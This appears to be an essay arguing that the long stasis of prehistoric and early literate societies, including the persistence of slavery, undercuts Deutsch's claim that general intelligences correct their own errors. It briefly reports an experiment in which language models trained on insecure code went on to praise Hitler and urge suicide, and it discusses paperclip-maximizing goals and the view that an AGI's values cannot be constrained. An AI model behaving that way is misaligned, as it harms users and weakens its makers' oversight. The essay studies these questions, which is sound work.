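# Static societies as counterexamples to error correction by general intelligences

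## The claim that any general intelligence can correct its errors

On an optimistic view of minds, any general intelligence can find and correct its own errors, including its moral errors. A general intelligence is a mind that can turn to any subject, unlike a system built for a fixed set of tasks. It corrects an error when it finds that an idea is false or wrong and replaces it with a better one. A moral error is a mistaken value or practice that its holders would have reason to give up; the usual example is the acceptance of slavery. This view is hard to reconcile with how long people took to correct many of their errors. People with modern brains have existed for about 300,000 years, but almost everything now called science is a few centuries old, and so are most of the moral reforms that people today would be ashamed to undo, such as the abolition of slavery.

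The physicist David Deutsch has given this view its fullest defence, building on the philosopher Karl Popper. The view matters in practice if artificial minds ever come to govern themselves or everyone. A successor civilization that started out with bad values could eventually outgrow them if general intelligence brings error correction with it, but otherwise those values might last as long as the civilization does.

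### Universal explainers

Deutsch's term *universal explainer* means a mind that can, given enough time and memory, understand anything that can be understood. He thinks that humans are universal explainers and that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be one too. His argument combines a fact about computers, a theory of how knowledge grows, and a claim about what the world is like.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single machine with a small set of elementary operations can, with the right program, carry out any computation that any other machine can. This property is called computational universality. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies it to minds. He argues that all thinking is a form of computation, so human brains can think anything that an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalize. The philosopher John Searle had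 objected that the computer is just the latest machine to serve as an analogy for the mind, after steam engines and telegraphs. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch replies that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics, so a universal computer can reproduce what a brain does because a brain is a physical object.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch addressed whether some thoughts need special hardware, using the case of a person born without the part of the brain that produces love or mathematical insight. That part exchanges electrical signals and chemicals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, and the person would then feel love or have the insight.

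But computational universality alone doesn't enable a system to create explanations. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, Deutsch remarks that the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. The chip can't explain anything because, on his account, it lacks knowledge, in particular the program that would let it create more.

Deutsch draws on Popper, who held that all knowledge grows by alternating conjecture and criticism, and that nobody derives a theory directly from data. A *conjecture* is a guess at an explanation. *Criticism* is any attempt to find out what is wrong with the guess, by experiment, argument or comparison with a rival guess. Deutsch's example is a prehistoric learner who watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling. To copy this, the learner has to guess what each action is for.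 Most first guesses will be wrong, because there are many more ways of being wrong than right, so the learner also needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating isn't enough, because it only shifts probability among existing guesses and can't produce a new one.

If this is right, a general intelligence must be able to correct errors, because children who couldn't would never learn to speak. This is probably Deutsch's best argument, and it is also why the long delay in human history needs explaining.

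The remaining step is the claim that a mind with a universal computer and the ability to conjecture and criticize can understand anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answered him in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a passage quoted at the start of the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He argues that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no added equipment could supply, then part of the world is not explicable, and Deutsch thinks that anyone who accepts this might as well have kept the myth of Persephone. He also told Patel that anyone who says something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable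 propositions, but "Maybe our brains aren't up to it" is not an explanation.

This step is much less secure than the one about computers, and several readers in that discussion attacked it. One pointed out that no human has infinite memory or can wipe and reload a brain, so a limit on quantity may amount to a limit on kind. Another said that a person with enough paper and time could work out a gigantic mathematical function by rote and understand nothing of the result. The claim is also hard to test, because people wouldn't notice the absence of an idea that no human could think of. Deutsch words the claim more carefully than some of his admirers do. He calls it his "guess" that every AI worth the name would be a general-purpose explainer, and he allows that there could be other levels of universality in between.

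Universality also puts no limit on how long understanding will take. In the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) points out that he may be a universal explainer, but he would still lose to Magnus Carlsen at chess. He was responding to Deutsch's statement that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense", which I think the example refutes. It doesn't refute the definition of universality, because the definition allows a mind as much time as it needs.

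### From facts to values

Deutsch extends this claim to morals by arguing that objectives "are ideas like any others", which a mind creates and modifies as it goes along. His 2012 essay *Creative blocks* likewise describes an AGI's values as moral and aesthetic ideas that inform its choices.

Deutsch gave the longer version of this argument to the writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*. He argues that morality is a body of ideas that grew out of earlier morality by error correction, much as physics grew out of earlier physics. He rejects the view that each moral judgement rests on a deeper one, down to a foundation that nothing can change because nothing lies beneath it. On that view, the foundation in humans would be things like food and sex, and in a badly designed AI it might be the production of paperclips. Deutsch replies that no knowledge has this structure, and that people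 immediately begin to revise their inborn desires and aversions. Some choose celibacy, and others take up parachuting, which turns an inborn fear of heights into a source of fun.

Deutsch's exchange with Pinker contains a separate argument, based on problem-solving. A machine built in 1900 to find ways of generating electricity, and able to think only about a fixed list of topics, would never invent nuclear power, because nobody then would have put the uranium atom on the list. Pinker accepted that such a machine must have no limits on what it could know, but asked why it must also have none on what it could want. He gave the example of a thermostat, which has a goal and never reconsiders it. Deutsch answered that a thermostat isn't creative. He argued that a creative machine would need values to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and that if it couldn't change those values,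 it would eventually get stuck.

It is unclear how much Deutsch's argument shows. A machine that can't revise its *working* goals will certainly get stuck, but the goal that made it want electricity might stay the same however often its plans change. And a mind that can revise its deepest values may revise them for the worse. To show that such a mind can also correct its values, Deutsch needs moral ideas to be better or worse in roughly the way theories are, and he needs criticism to be a way of finding out which are better. He believes both, and anyone who agrees can draw the hopeful conclusion that a generally intelligent successor to humanity could come to see what was wrong with its values, even if they began as cruel or petty.

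### Who holds the claim, and how strongly

Deutsch mostly claims only that a general intelligence could correct its errors. When Harris asked him whether some deep principle of computation or knowledge rules out a disastrous AI, he said no, and that he was not proposing a "magical force for good". He said that minds must be universal, but that a good outcome is only available to people who play their cards right. Whether AIs improve, he said, will depend on their culture, which will at first be the culture of their makers. He attaches the same condition in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, where he sees no reason to expect enmity from AGIs that grow up among decent citizens and without mental shackles. So Deutsch does not think that general intelligence is enough for moral correction, though readers often come away with the impression that he does.

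Some people Deutsch has influenced go further. Elliot Temple, a writer in the same Popperian tradition whom a commenter quotes at length beneath Häggström's post, thinks designing an AGI with built-in values is a lost cause, because it means trying to limit a universal system without destroying most of what it can do. His claim, about what outsiders can't prevent, is stronger than one about what the mind can achieve. Other admirers go further still and expect a mind that surpasses humans intellectually to surpass them morally as well, because they think moral progress depends on better explanations.

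The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar position in his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, without any theory of universality. He argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. Because he thinks knowledge makes people morally better, he can't also hold that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. But he claims only a tendency, and says that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips is possible, though not easy to get. His main example is the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists, but this is a single war, and he names Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as exceptions. The reforms he lists are also recent, and come from the period of history that best supports his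 view.

More recent evidence comes from a 2025 experiment in which a group including the AI researcher Owain Evans trained language models to write insecure code. The same models then praised Hitler and urged users to kill themselves. Aaronson, in *The Evil Vector*, called this the most surprising and important discovery so far in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. An optimist could read it as a sign that good traits are correlated too. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, treats it as a positive but minor update. "Minor" seems right here, because the experiment shows that training a model in one bad behavior can produce others, but not whether a system's values improve as it learns more.

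Some academic philosophers have made cautious versions of the case, which Leonard Dung describes and argues against in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may have a common source, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. A highly capable system would then tend to have both, though Railton doesn't say that it must. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to do so too. An essay from the research organisation Forethought argues that if humanity hands control to AIs at all, it should choose AIs that philosophize carefully, because others might lock in this century's moral beliefs. Humanity wouldn't need to choose on those grounds if every general intelligence were going to correct its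 moral errors anyway.

The standard rival view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Dung defends it and adds that a paperclip-maximizing machine might reason about ethics better than any human and still have no motive to change its goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips.

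### Differences between people

A more direct objection to universality is based on what individual people manage to learn. Patel pointed out to Deutsch that between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans score at the lowest level of a national adult literacy survey, meaning they can't reliably find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have come up with the theory of quantum computing. If they couldn't, it seems that not all humans are universal explainers.

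Deutsch accepts that brain damage can leave a person below the threshold. But he says a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain, so the cause must be "software", meaning what people already know, what they want, and the culture they learned it from. He compares these people with his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's relatives quickly learned languages they had never wished to speak when they were forced to migrate. Someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and fear instead of logic would have to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computing, but could still do it.

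Patel, unsatisfied, asked why people would choose worse-paid work and choose to do badly in tests. He also cited the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, which correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as scores from the same people tested on two different days. Skull size, he added, correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch replied that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies control for only a few of the things that might matter. He suggested that parents and other adults may unconsciously respond to some trait that twins share, and that this treatment at the age of three or four may be why their scores are similar.

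This is a weak account of the twin data. Deutsch names no such trait, and Patel's explanation, that some people have less cognitive power, is simpler. But Patel's evidence doesn't quite refute universality. Even if genes make some people much slower learners or give them less working memory, Deutsch's definition sets speed and memory aside, so someone who would need three hundred years to finish a physics degree can still be a universal explainer. Nobody lives that long, so the objection makes the principle much less reassuring in practice without refuting it. It also shows how hard the principle is to test, since any failure to learn can be attributed to time, motive or culture.

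Harris then posed a more extreme version, in which a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100 and the world now held seven billion people, none of whom could begin to understand Turing's work. Deutsch disputed the premise about IQ, but said that this "nightmare scenario" had actually happened for almost all of human existence. People could have done everything that people do now, but they didn't because their culture was wrong. This is a counterexample to relying on general intelligence for error correction, and it comes from the view's main defender. The members of what Deutsch calls static societies, which change too slowly for anyone living in them to notice, had brains like those of people alive today. By his account, they were conjecturing and criticizing whenever a child learned to talk or light a fire. Yet for thousands of generations they left most of their errors about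 how nature works and how to treat one another uncorrected, so artificial minds might also fail to correct most of theirs.

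## How slowly knowledge and morals changed before modern times

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 315,000 years old, according to *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence*. These people had faces much like those of people today and brains of modern size, but their braincases were long instead of round. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* suggests on this basis that brain shape, and possibly brain function, kept evolving within the species. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* that braincases reached their present form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

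It is debatable when people with fully modern brains first appeared. At 25 years per generation, about 12,000 generations lived between the people of Jebel Irhoud and the first farmers. Counting from 35,000 years ago instead gives a little under 1,000. Even the shorter period is a very long time to go without science, given that fewer than 14 generations have passed since Newton's *Principia*.

### The sapient paradox

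Archaeologists divide most of this time by its tools. In the Middle Paleolithic, called the Middle Stone Age in Africa, people mostly struck flakes from prepared stone cores and made them into points and scrapers. The Upper Paleolithic began in Europe when modern humans arrived there about 40,000 years ago. New types of tools then appeared more quickly, and jewelry, cave art and ivory figurines became much more common, according to Nautilus' *The Modern Mind May Be 100,000 Years Old*. Farming began less than 11,000 years ago, and writing is only about 5,000 years old.

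The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called the long gap between the appearance of modern human bodies and the rise of complex societies the *sapient paradox*. In *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies* (2001), he argued that the human body and brain had reached their present form at least 40,000 years ago, but that the temples, pyramids and cities that most obviously distinguish people from other animals all date from the last six or seven thousand years. In the talk *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he put the origin of the species at 200,000 years ago and asked, "So what took so long?"

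Renfrew used to tell academic audiences that "nothing very much of interest happened" in the 30,000 years after modern humans entered Europe, though he agreed when specialists in the period told him this was an exaggeration. People learned to strike long blades from stone and to shape bone, antler and ivory. They wore beads, buried their dead and fetched good flint from farther away. In France and Spain they painted the caves of Lascaux, Chauvet and Altamira. Renfrew still thought that, apart from the paintings, little of this would greatly interest an untrained observer or a visitor from another planet.

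That standard favors people who build in stone. A band that moves camp every few weeks has no reason to build ziggurats, and its members might know a great deal about animals, plants and weather that leaves nothing for archaeologists to find. Renfrew insisted that he was not disparaging foragers. He described human "hardware" as unchanged for 40,000 years and attributed the differences to "software", meaning learned patterns of thought and behavior. Deutsch used the same word to explain differences between individuals.

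Renfrew concluded that the presence of *Homo sapiens* was necessary for complex behavior but not sufficient. He thought settled life made the difference, and pointed to the Native Americans of the northwest coast, who had plenty of food, lived in permanent villages and developed an elaborate social order without farming. He also noted that a society can have a useful idea for centuries and never exploit it. People in ancient Mesoamerica made toys with wheels, but nobody in the Americas used the wheel for transport until Europeans came, though Renfrew allowed that a lack of oxen and horses may explain this.

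### Whether there was a revolution 50,000 years ago

If human brains had changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, much of the paradox would disappear, because earlier people would not have been general intelligences in the relevant sense. Many archaeologists once believed something like this. A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare dates the first fully modern behavior in Africa to roughly 50,000 years ago. It also sets a strict test for claims of older art, requiring fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers.

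McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, disputed this "human revolution" model. Its supporters had inferred that the brain was reorganized, and perhaps that language originated, because modern behaviors seemed to appear together. McBrearty and Brooks replied that blades, bone tools, pigments, long-distance exchange and other supposed novelties appear in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. They argued that Africans developed these behaviors gradually and later carried them to other continents.

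Later finds have mostly supported their dates. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people engraved a grid on a piece of ochre, a red mineral pigment, and wore shell beads about 70,000 years ago. *A 100,000-Year-Old Ochre-Processing Workshop at Blombos Cave* (Henshilwood and colleagues, 2011) describes shells in which people had mixed pigment much earlier. Perforated shells from the Grotte des Pigeons in Morocco are 82,000 years old (Christian, 2007, *Découverte coquillages percés au Maroc*). Neanderthals also used pigments and beads, and American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* uses those finds to question whether symbols set *Homo sapiens* apart.

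The gradual account also has difficulties. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region and found neither a threshold at which a complete modern package appeared nor a steady accumulation across the continent. Innovations appeared in different places at different times and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of stasis in between. They take this as evidence that people had similar mental abilities but expressed them to varying degrees. They think it took many millennia for people to become numerous and connected enough for improvements to build on one another. If they are right, a late change in the brain can't explain the delay.

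The number of symbolic objects still jumps about 40,000 to 45,000 years ago, and some archaeologists have suspected that this is only because older objects rotted away. Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, corrected the counts for such losses and found that the jump remained, with no gradual rise before it. They added that research bias may explain much of the jump. Archaeologists have dug far more in some regions and periods than in others, and correcting for decay can't fix that.

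### Techniques that came and went

Southern Africa has the best-known cases of early inventions that did not last. *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation* dates the Still Bay, a tradition of finely made stone points, to between about 77,000 and 73,000 years ago. Its makers heated stone to improve it and pressed off small flakes to finish the edge. The Howiesons Poort followed between about 65,000 and 59,000 years ago. Its makers blunted one edge of small blades so they could fix them into handles or shafts. Both traditions disappeared, and later people in the region did not simply build on them.

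On these dates each tradition lasted a few thousand years, which suggests that people could invent quickly and also lose what they had invented. But the dates are disputed, and *Refining Our Understanding of Howiesons Poort Lithic Technology* describes two chronologies. Jacobs and colleagues estimate that the Howiesons Poort lasted about 5,300 years. Tribolo and colleagues, using burnt stones and sediment from the Diepkloof rock shelter, estimate that it lasted from about 109,000 to 52,000 years ago, more than ten times as long. The longer chronology would make the Howiesons Poort an example of stasis rather than a short-lived tradition.

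The Howiesons Poort style may not have disappeared abruptly either. Soriano, Villa and colleagues (2015), in *The Still Bay and Howiesons Poort at Sibudu and Blombos*, compared thousands of stone pieces and found that toolmakers gave up the style gradually. They also found the Still Bay tools at the two sites so different that it is doubtful whether they belong to one culture. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* describes technology as much more varied in the period after the Howiesons Poort.

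Losses did happen in prehistory, and Tasmania is the usual example. The southern African sites show more securely that people did not automatically keep a good technique and build on it. Long periods of little invention, broken by short bursts, are common in the prehistoric record, and *Game-Changing Innovations* notes that archaeologists find smaller bursts within those long periods when they look closely.

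### Measuring the pace

To see how fast culture changes, Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in the dimensions of manufactured things, such as the width of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the length of farmhouses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. He expressed both in *darwins*. If a dimension averages *x₁* at one time and *x₂* at a later one, its rate of change is

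(ln *x₂* − ln *x₁*) / Δ*t*,

where Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. The logarithm makes the measure proportional, so that a pot and a longhouse that both grow by a tenth in the same time have the same rate.

Perreault found that culture changes faster than bodies do. Over a thousand years, a typical dimension changes by about 42 per cent in an artefact and about 6 per cent in an animal. Over one year, the figures are 2.2 and 1.4 per cent. His model also implies that an artefact would change by about 11 per cent in fifty years. Over a lifetime of that length, arrowheads that began 30 millimetres wide would become about 3 millimetres wider or narrower, which people might well not notice.

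He also found that change looks slower when archaeologists measure it over longer intervals. If a style changes over one century and changes back over the next, comparing the start with the end shows no change. Dates for older sites tend to be farther apart, so some of the apparent slowness of change in early societies comes from how their remains are measured. This is a reason to be cautious about calling an early society static.

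Perreault's study can't show how much of the slowness in the Paleolithic this explains, because his examples of manufactured objects come from later periods. He also measured change rather than improvement, and a clay pipe stem may grow narrower for a hundred years without anyone having corrected an error. Some methods also stay the same because they work. Perreault gives the example of Japanese smiths, who made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

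The complexity of tools is a closer measure of accumulated knowledge. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, studied how many steps people needed to make their stone tools. They wanted to know when toolmakers began to depend on *cumulative culture*, meaning improvements that build up over generations until no individual could invent the result alone. They compared these tools with those of chimpanzees and other primates, flakes struck at random, and attempts by modern people untrained in stoneworking.

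ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the results:

| Years ago | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

For 2.7 million years, the most complicated sequence hardly exceeded what a beginner could manage. Complexity began to increase long before *Homo sapiens*, so the earliest members of the species probably inherited a culture that could already accumulate improvements. The species still took about 300,000 years to develop farming.

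The broadest recent survey, Colagè and d'Errico's *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025), lists 103 practices that appeared during the Paleolithic, including simple stone flaking, bows, fish hooks, poisons, burials and written number symbols. It dates each from when archaeologists begin to find it regularly. On average, one new practice appeared every 32,000 years, although this figure depends on how finely the list divides practices. Colagè and d'Errico infer that people could explain techniques to one another by 600,000 years ago, and that the period between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language.

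They also tested whether poor preservation had distorted the order of events. They scored each practice for how well its traces survive and how easily archaeologists can detect them. Together, these scores explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the dates. This suggests that preservation did little to distort the order of the practices on the list, but no such test can cover practices that left no trace, and that gap could be serious. In *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (2025), Stibbard-Hawkes examined the belongings of present-day African foragers, whose minds are as modern as anyone's, and found that their symbolic life might leave very little for archaeologists to find.

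Prehistoric people may have known and invented more than their tools suggest. They are much less likely to have had anything like modern science, which depends on instruments and written results. The claim that technical knowledge grew slowly is therefore well supported, though the exact pace is uncertain.

### Morals before writing

The evidence about morals is far worse. Perreault warned that his rates might not apply to social norms, and there is no comparable measure for prehistoric norms. Bones can show that someone died of an arrow wound, and graves can show that a few people were buried with more than others, but neither can show whether other people approved. Writing has existed for less than 2 per cent of the time since Jebel Irhoud, and there is no direct record from before then of anyone defending or attacking a custom.

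Researchers fill the gap with studies of recent foragers, but these people do not live just as Ice Age foragers did. Their societies have histories as long as any other, as Renfrew pointed out, and many have traded with farmers or lost their best land to them. The studies can do little more than suggest that a custom common among recent foragers on several continents is old.

Violence leaves the best physical evidence. *New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene* (Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues, 2021) reports wounds on 41 of 61 re-examined skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan at least 13,400 years old. Some people had both healed and fresh wounds, which suggests repeated raids rather than one massacre. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker (2011) averaged a set of prehistoric sites and estimated that violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths,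 far above the rate in modern states. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson (2013) objected in *Pinker's List* that the sites were included because they were unusually violent. His objection is a good one, and nearly all the sites date from the last 14,000 years. Nobody knows whether violence rose, fell or stayed level during the 300,000 years before that.

Infanticide is even harder to trace, because a dead newborn usually looks the same whatever the cause. In *Homicide*, Daly and Wilson (1988) found infanticide in anthropologists' reports on 39 of 60 societies. Parents killed babies who were deformed, were twins, had no father to support them or were born too soon after an older child. Infanticide was also legal in some literate societies, and Roman emperors did not make it a capital crime until 374. It is reasonable to guess that the practice is very old, but that guess is based on recent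 reports.

### How foragers restrain would-be rulers

Recent foragers seem active and critical on one moral subject, equality. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, surveyed 48 small societies and asked how they stayed roughly equal. Boehm thought that they worked at it, whereas the older explanation was that people with few possessions have little to be unequal about. When a man began to give orders or take too much, the others criticized and mocked him. If that failed, they ignored his instructions, removed him from leadership or moved away. In some cases they killed him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, because the group jointly dominates anyone who tries to dominate it.

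In *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (1969), the anthropologist Richard Lee described buying the largest ox he could find as a gift for the !Kung people he was studying. For days they told him that it was a bag of bones, but it turned out to be excellent. They explained that they always belittled a hunter's kill so that success wouldn't make him proud and dangerous.

The foragers in Boehm's study could recognize a moral wrong, discuss it and put it right, sometimes at great risk. But they were enforcing a standard that everyone already shared, which is different from correcting the standard itself. Enforcement may even have made the standard harder to correct. Perreault cites Boehm's study, among others, to support the claim that people who depart from their group's norms risk punishment, which slows cultural change. A person who proposed a new way of sharing meat might face the same ridicule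 as one who tried to take it all.

It is also uncertain how far back this equality goes. In *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, Singh and Glowacki (2022) argue that many early people probably lived in larger, more settled and less equal groups wherever food was plentiful. Farmers and states later took those places, so anthropologists never met foragers there. At Sungir in Russia, about 34,000 years ago, mourners buried a man and two children with more than 13,000 ivory beads, which must have taken years to make.

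### The case for political experiment

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow (2021) go further in *The Dawn of Everything*, rejecting the picture of prehistoric people as stuck in one simple way of life and arguing that our ancestors knowingly tried out different political arrangements. Much of their evidence comes from societies that changed their arrangements with the seasons. On the North American plains, the Cheyenne and Lakota gave some men the power to whip and imprison others during the buffalo hunts. These men lost that power when the hunt ended, and different groups held it in different years. Among the Nambikwara of Brazil, chiefs gave orders while people foraged in small bands, but relied on persuasion when everyone gathered in villages for the rainy season.

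Graeber and Wengrow think that people who switched between two social systems every year could hardly mistake either one for a law of nature. They suggest that rich burials like the one at Sungir, and great gathering places like Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, reflect similar switching in the distant past. They also argue that neighboring societies sometimes defined themselves by their differences from each other. Foragers on the northwest coast kept slaves in large numbers, while many in California did not, and Graeber and Wengrow read this as a deliberate refusal. They ask how people lost the freedom to change their arrangements and "got stuck", rather than how inequality began.

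Reviewers admired the book's range but doubted many of its inferences. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2021), in *Digging for Utopia*, complained that it too easily treats a lack of evidence for rulers in some early cities as evidence that the inhabitants governed themselves. The historian Walter Scheidel (2022), in *Resetting History's Dial?*, thought that it gives too little weight to material conditions and to the general spread of hierarchy after farming. The seasonal examples come from recent centuries, and a few graves are too little evidence for applying them to the Ice Age.

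Graeber and Wengrow's best examples show that people without writing could treat politics as something to arrange, which is a serious problem for the view that morals were fixed in all early societies. But a society that changed its chiefs' powers every spring may have made the same change each year for five hundred years. Evidence of error correction would have to show that people tried an arrangement, judged it bad and kept something better, and prehistoric remains almost never show this.

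The counterexample is therefore stronger for technology than for morals, because evidence of slow technical change spans the whole existence of our species, while the claim that morals stood still for as long is a conjecture. The better evidence of lasting moral error comes from societies with writing.

### Slavery and its abolition

Slavery is the clearest case, because written records of it span more than 4,000 years. The laws of Ur-Nammu, from Mesopotamia in about 2100 BCE, regulate it as an ordinary part of life. The laws of Hammurabi, three or four centuries later, set the death penalty for hiding a runaway slave. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson found slavery on every inhabited continent and among peoples at every level of political organization. The philosophers of Athens lived with it, as did the societies that produced the Bible and the Qur'an.

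Slavery as an institution most likely spread with settled life, so people failed to correct it for several thousand years, not for the several hundred thousand that our species has existed. It is rare among mobile foragers, who have little work for a captive to do and no good way to stop one from leaving. The foragers of the northwest coast of North America who kept slaves lived in villages and stored large amounts of salmon.

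During those millennia, many people criticized cruel masters or said that certain people should not be slaves. Christians and Muslims, for example, each objected to the enslavement of their fellow believers. Few people attacked slavery itself. Alcidamas, a Greek orator of the fourth century BCE, said that nature had made no one a slave. Aristotle's *Politics* mentions opponents who thought slavery was unjust because it was only a convention, and then defends slavery. In China, the emperor Wang Mang banned the trade in slaves in 9 CE but had to withdraw the ban three years later. Around 380, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached that nobody could own a being made in the image of God. His sermon is probably the most thorough attack on slavery to survive from the ancient world, but it did not lead to a movement against slavery.

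Slaves ran away and rebelled wherever they could, but even successful rebels usually wanted to escape slavery, not abolish it. In the ninth century, African slaves in southern Iraq held out against the caliph's armies for fourteen years, and their leader promised them slaves of their own. The historian David Brion Davis stressed in *The Problem of Slavery in Western Culture* (1966) how new it was in the eighteenth century for large numbers of people to see slavery as an evil that should be abolished.

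Change after that was very fast. Four Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688, and their own church set it aside. By 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia were expelling members who owned slaves. Twelve men founded a society against the slave trade in London in 1787, and five years later Parliament received 519 petitions on the subject. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in most of its colonies, though it paid the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. The slaves of Saint-Domingue freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791 and created Haiti. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil in 1888, so legal slavery disappeared from the Americas within about a century of the London society's founding. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981.

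Historians have long disputed whether argument brought about abolition. Eric Williams's *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) held that Britain abolished the slave trade, and then slavery, largely because its West Indian colonies were losing their economic value. If economic decline fully explained abolition, it would tell us little about how moral errors are corrected. But Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) showed that the British slave trade was still large and profitable when Parliament ended it. Economic interests shaped the timing and terms of abolition, and slave revolts made the system harder to maintain, but it is hard to explain those 519 petitions without supposing that many people had changed their minds about what was right.

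The reform was also less complete than its dates suggest. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each put millions of people to forced labor in the twentieth century, and the International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people worldwide were in forced labor in 2021. Still, governments that use forced labor now usually deny it, whereas ancient Rome practiced slavery openly.

Nothing suggests that people's brains improved between Gregory's sermon and the London petitions. Both audiences had access to the basic objection to slavery, which was not hard to understand. Yet for more than a thousand years, that objection was not enough to end slavery.

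### Slow change and uncorrected error

A custom that lasts for 10,000 years counts as an uncorrected error here only if its holders would have had reason to give it up. Slow change alone does not show that they would have.

Volk and Atkinson (2013), in *Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation*, estimated from recent foragers and historical populations that nearly half of all children died before adulthood, many of them from infections. Counting this as a failure of knowledge doesn't depend on modern tastes, because parents everywhere had a reason to want to prevent it. Clean hands and boiled water would have saved some of the children, and people had had fire since before *Homo sapiens* existed. But they didn't know how infections spread, so for generations they blamed the deaths on spirits, curses or bad air.

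Moral cases need more care, because a harsh practice may not be a mistake. A forager who walks many miles a week and has no milk but her own may be unable to keep two infants alive. Killing one twin may then have been terrible but better than her other choices. In a rich country with adoption and baby formula, the same act would be murder. Her descendants seem to have escaped her circumstances rather than corrected her error. They escaped by learning things, so slow growth of knowledge can keep a harsh practice in place even among people with good moral judgement.

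Some customs got worse. Skeletons from many regions indicate that early farmers were shorter and sicklier than the foragers before them. The political scientist James Scott (2017), in *Against the Grain*, argues that the first states depended on captives and on peasants who would have left if they could. If Boehm is right about foragers, then hereditary kings and mass slavery were errors that farming societies added, and later reformers partly restored a freedom people had once had. Such reversals do not fit the idea that our species slowly improved from its moral starting point. They also count against the expectation that general intelligence corrects errors by itself, since the people who built the slave states were as intelligent as the people who had lived without them.

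Philosophers disagree about how to judge these changes. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), treats ethics as a social technology that people invented tens of thousands of years ago to deal with the conflicts that arise when sympathy runs out. He counts a change as progress if it makes ethics better at that job. In *Moral Progress* (2021), he develops the idea that progress means solving problems and does not require getting closer to a final moral truth. By this standard, a forager band's rule about sharing can be a good solution for its members, however long they keep it. He also thinks people should look for errors by asking who suffers under an arrangement and whether anyone has listened to them.

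Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, give more weight to circumstances. They focus mainly on *inclusivity*, the extension of moral concern to strangers and outsiders. They argue that people are flexible by nature, and that morality tends to become narrow and hostile when infection, violence or scarcity makes outsiders look dangerous, and to widen when life is safe and institutions keep the peace. On this theory, many early societies were narrow because their conditions were harsh, and a tribe that distrusted strangers may often have been right to. Buchanan and Powell do not conclude that this made narrowness good. They also hold that a welcome change in behavior isn't moral progress in the full sense if it happens by luck, with no improvement in how people think or feel about right and wrong.

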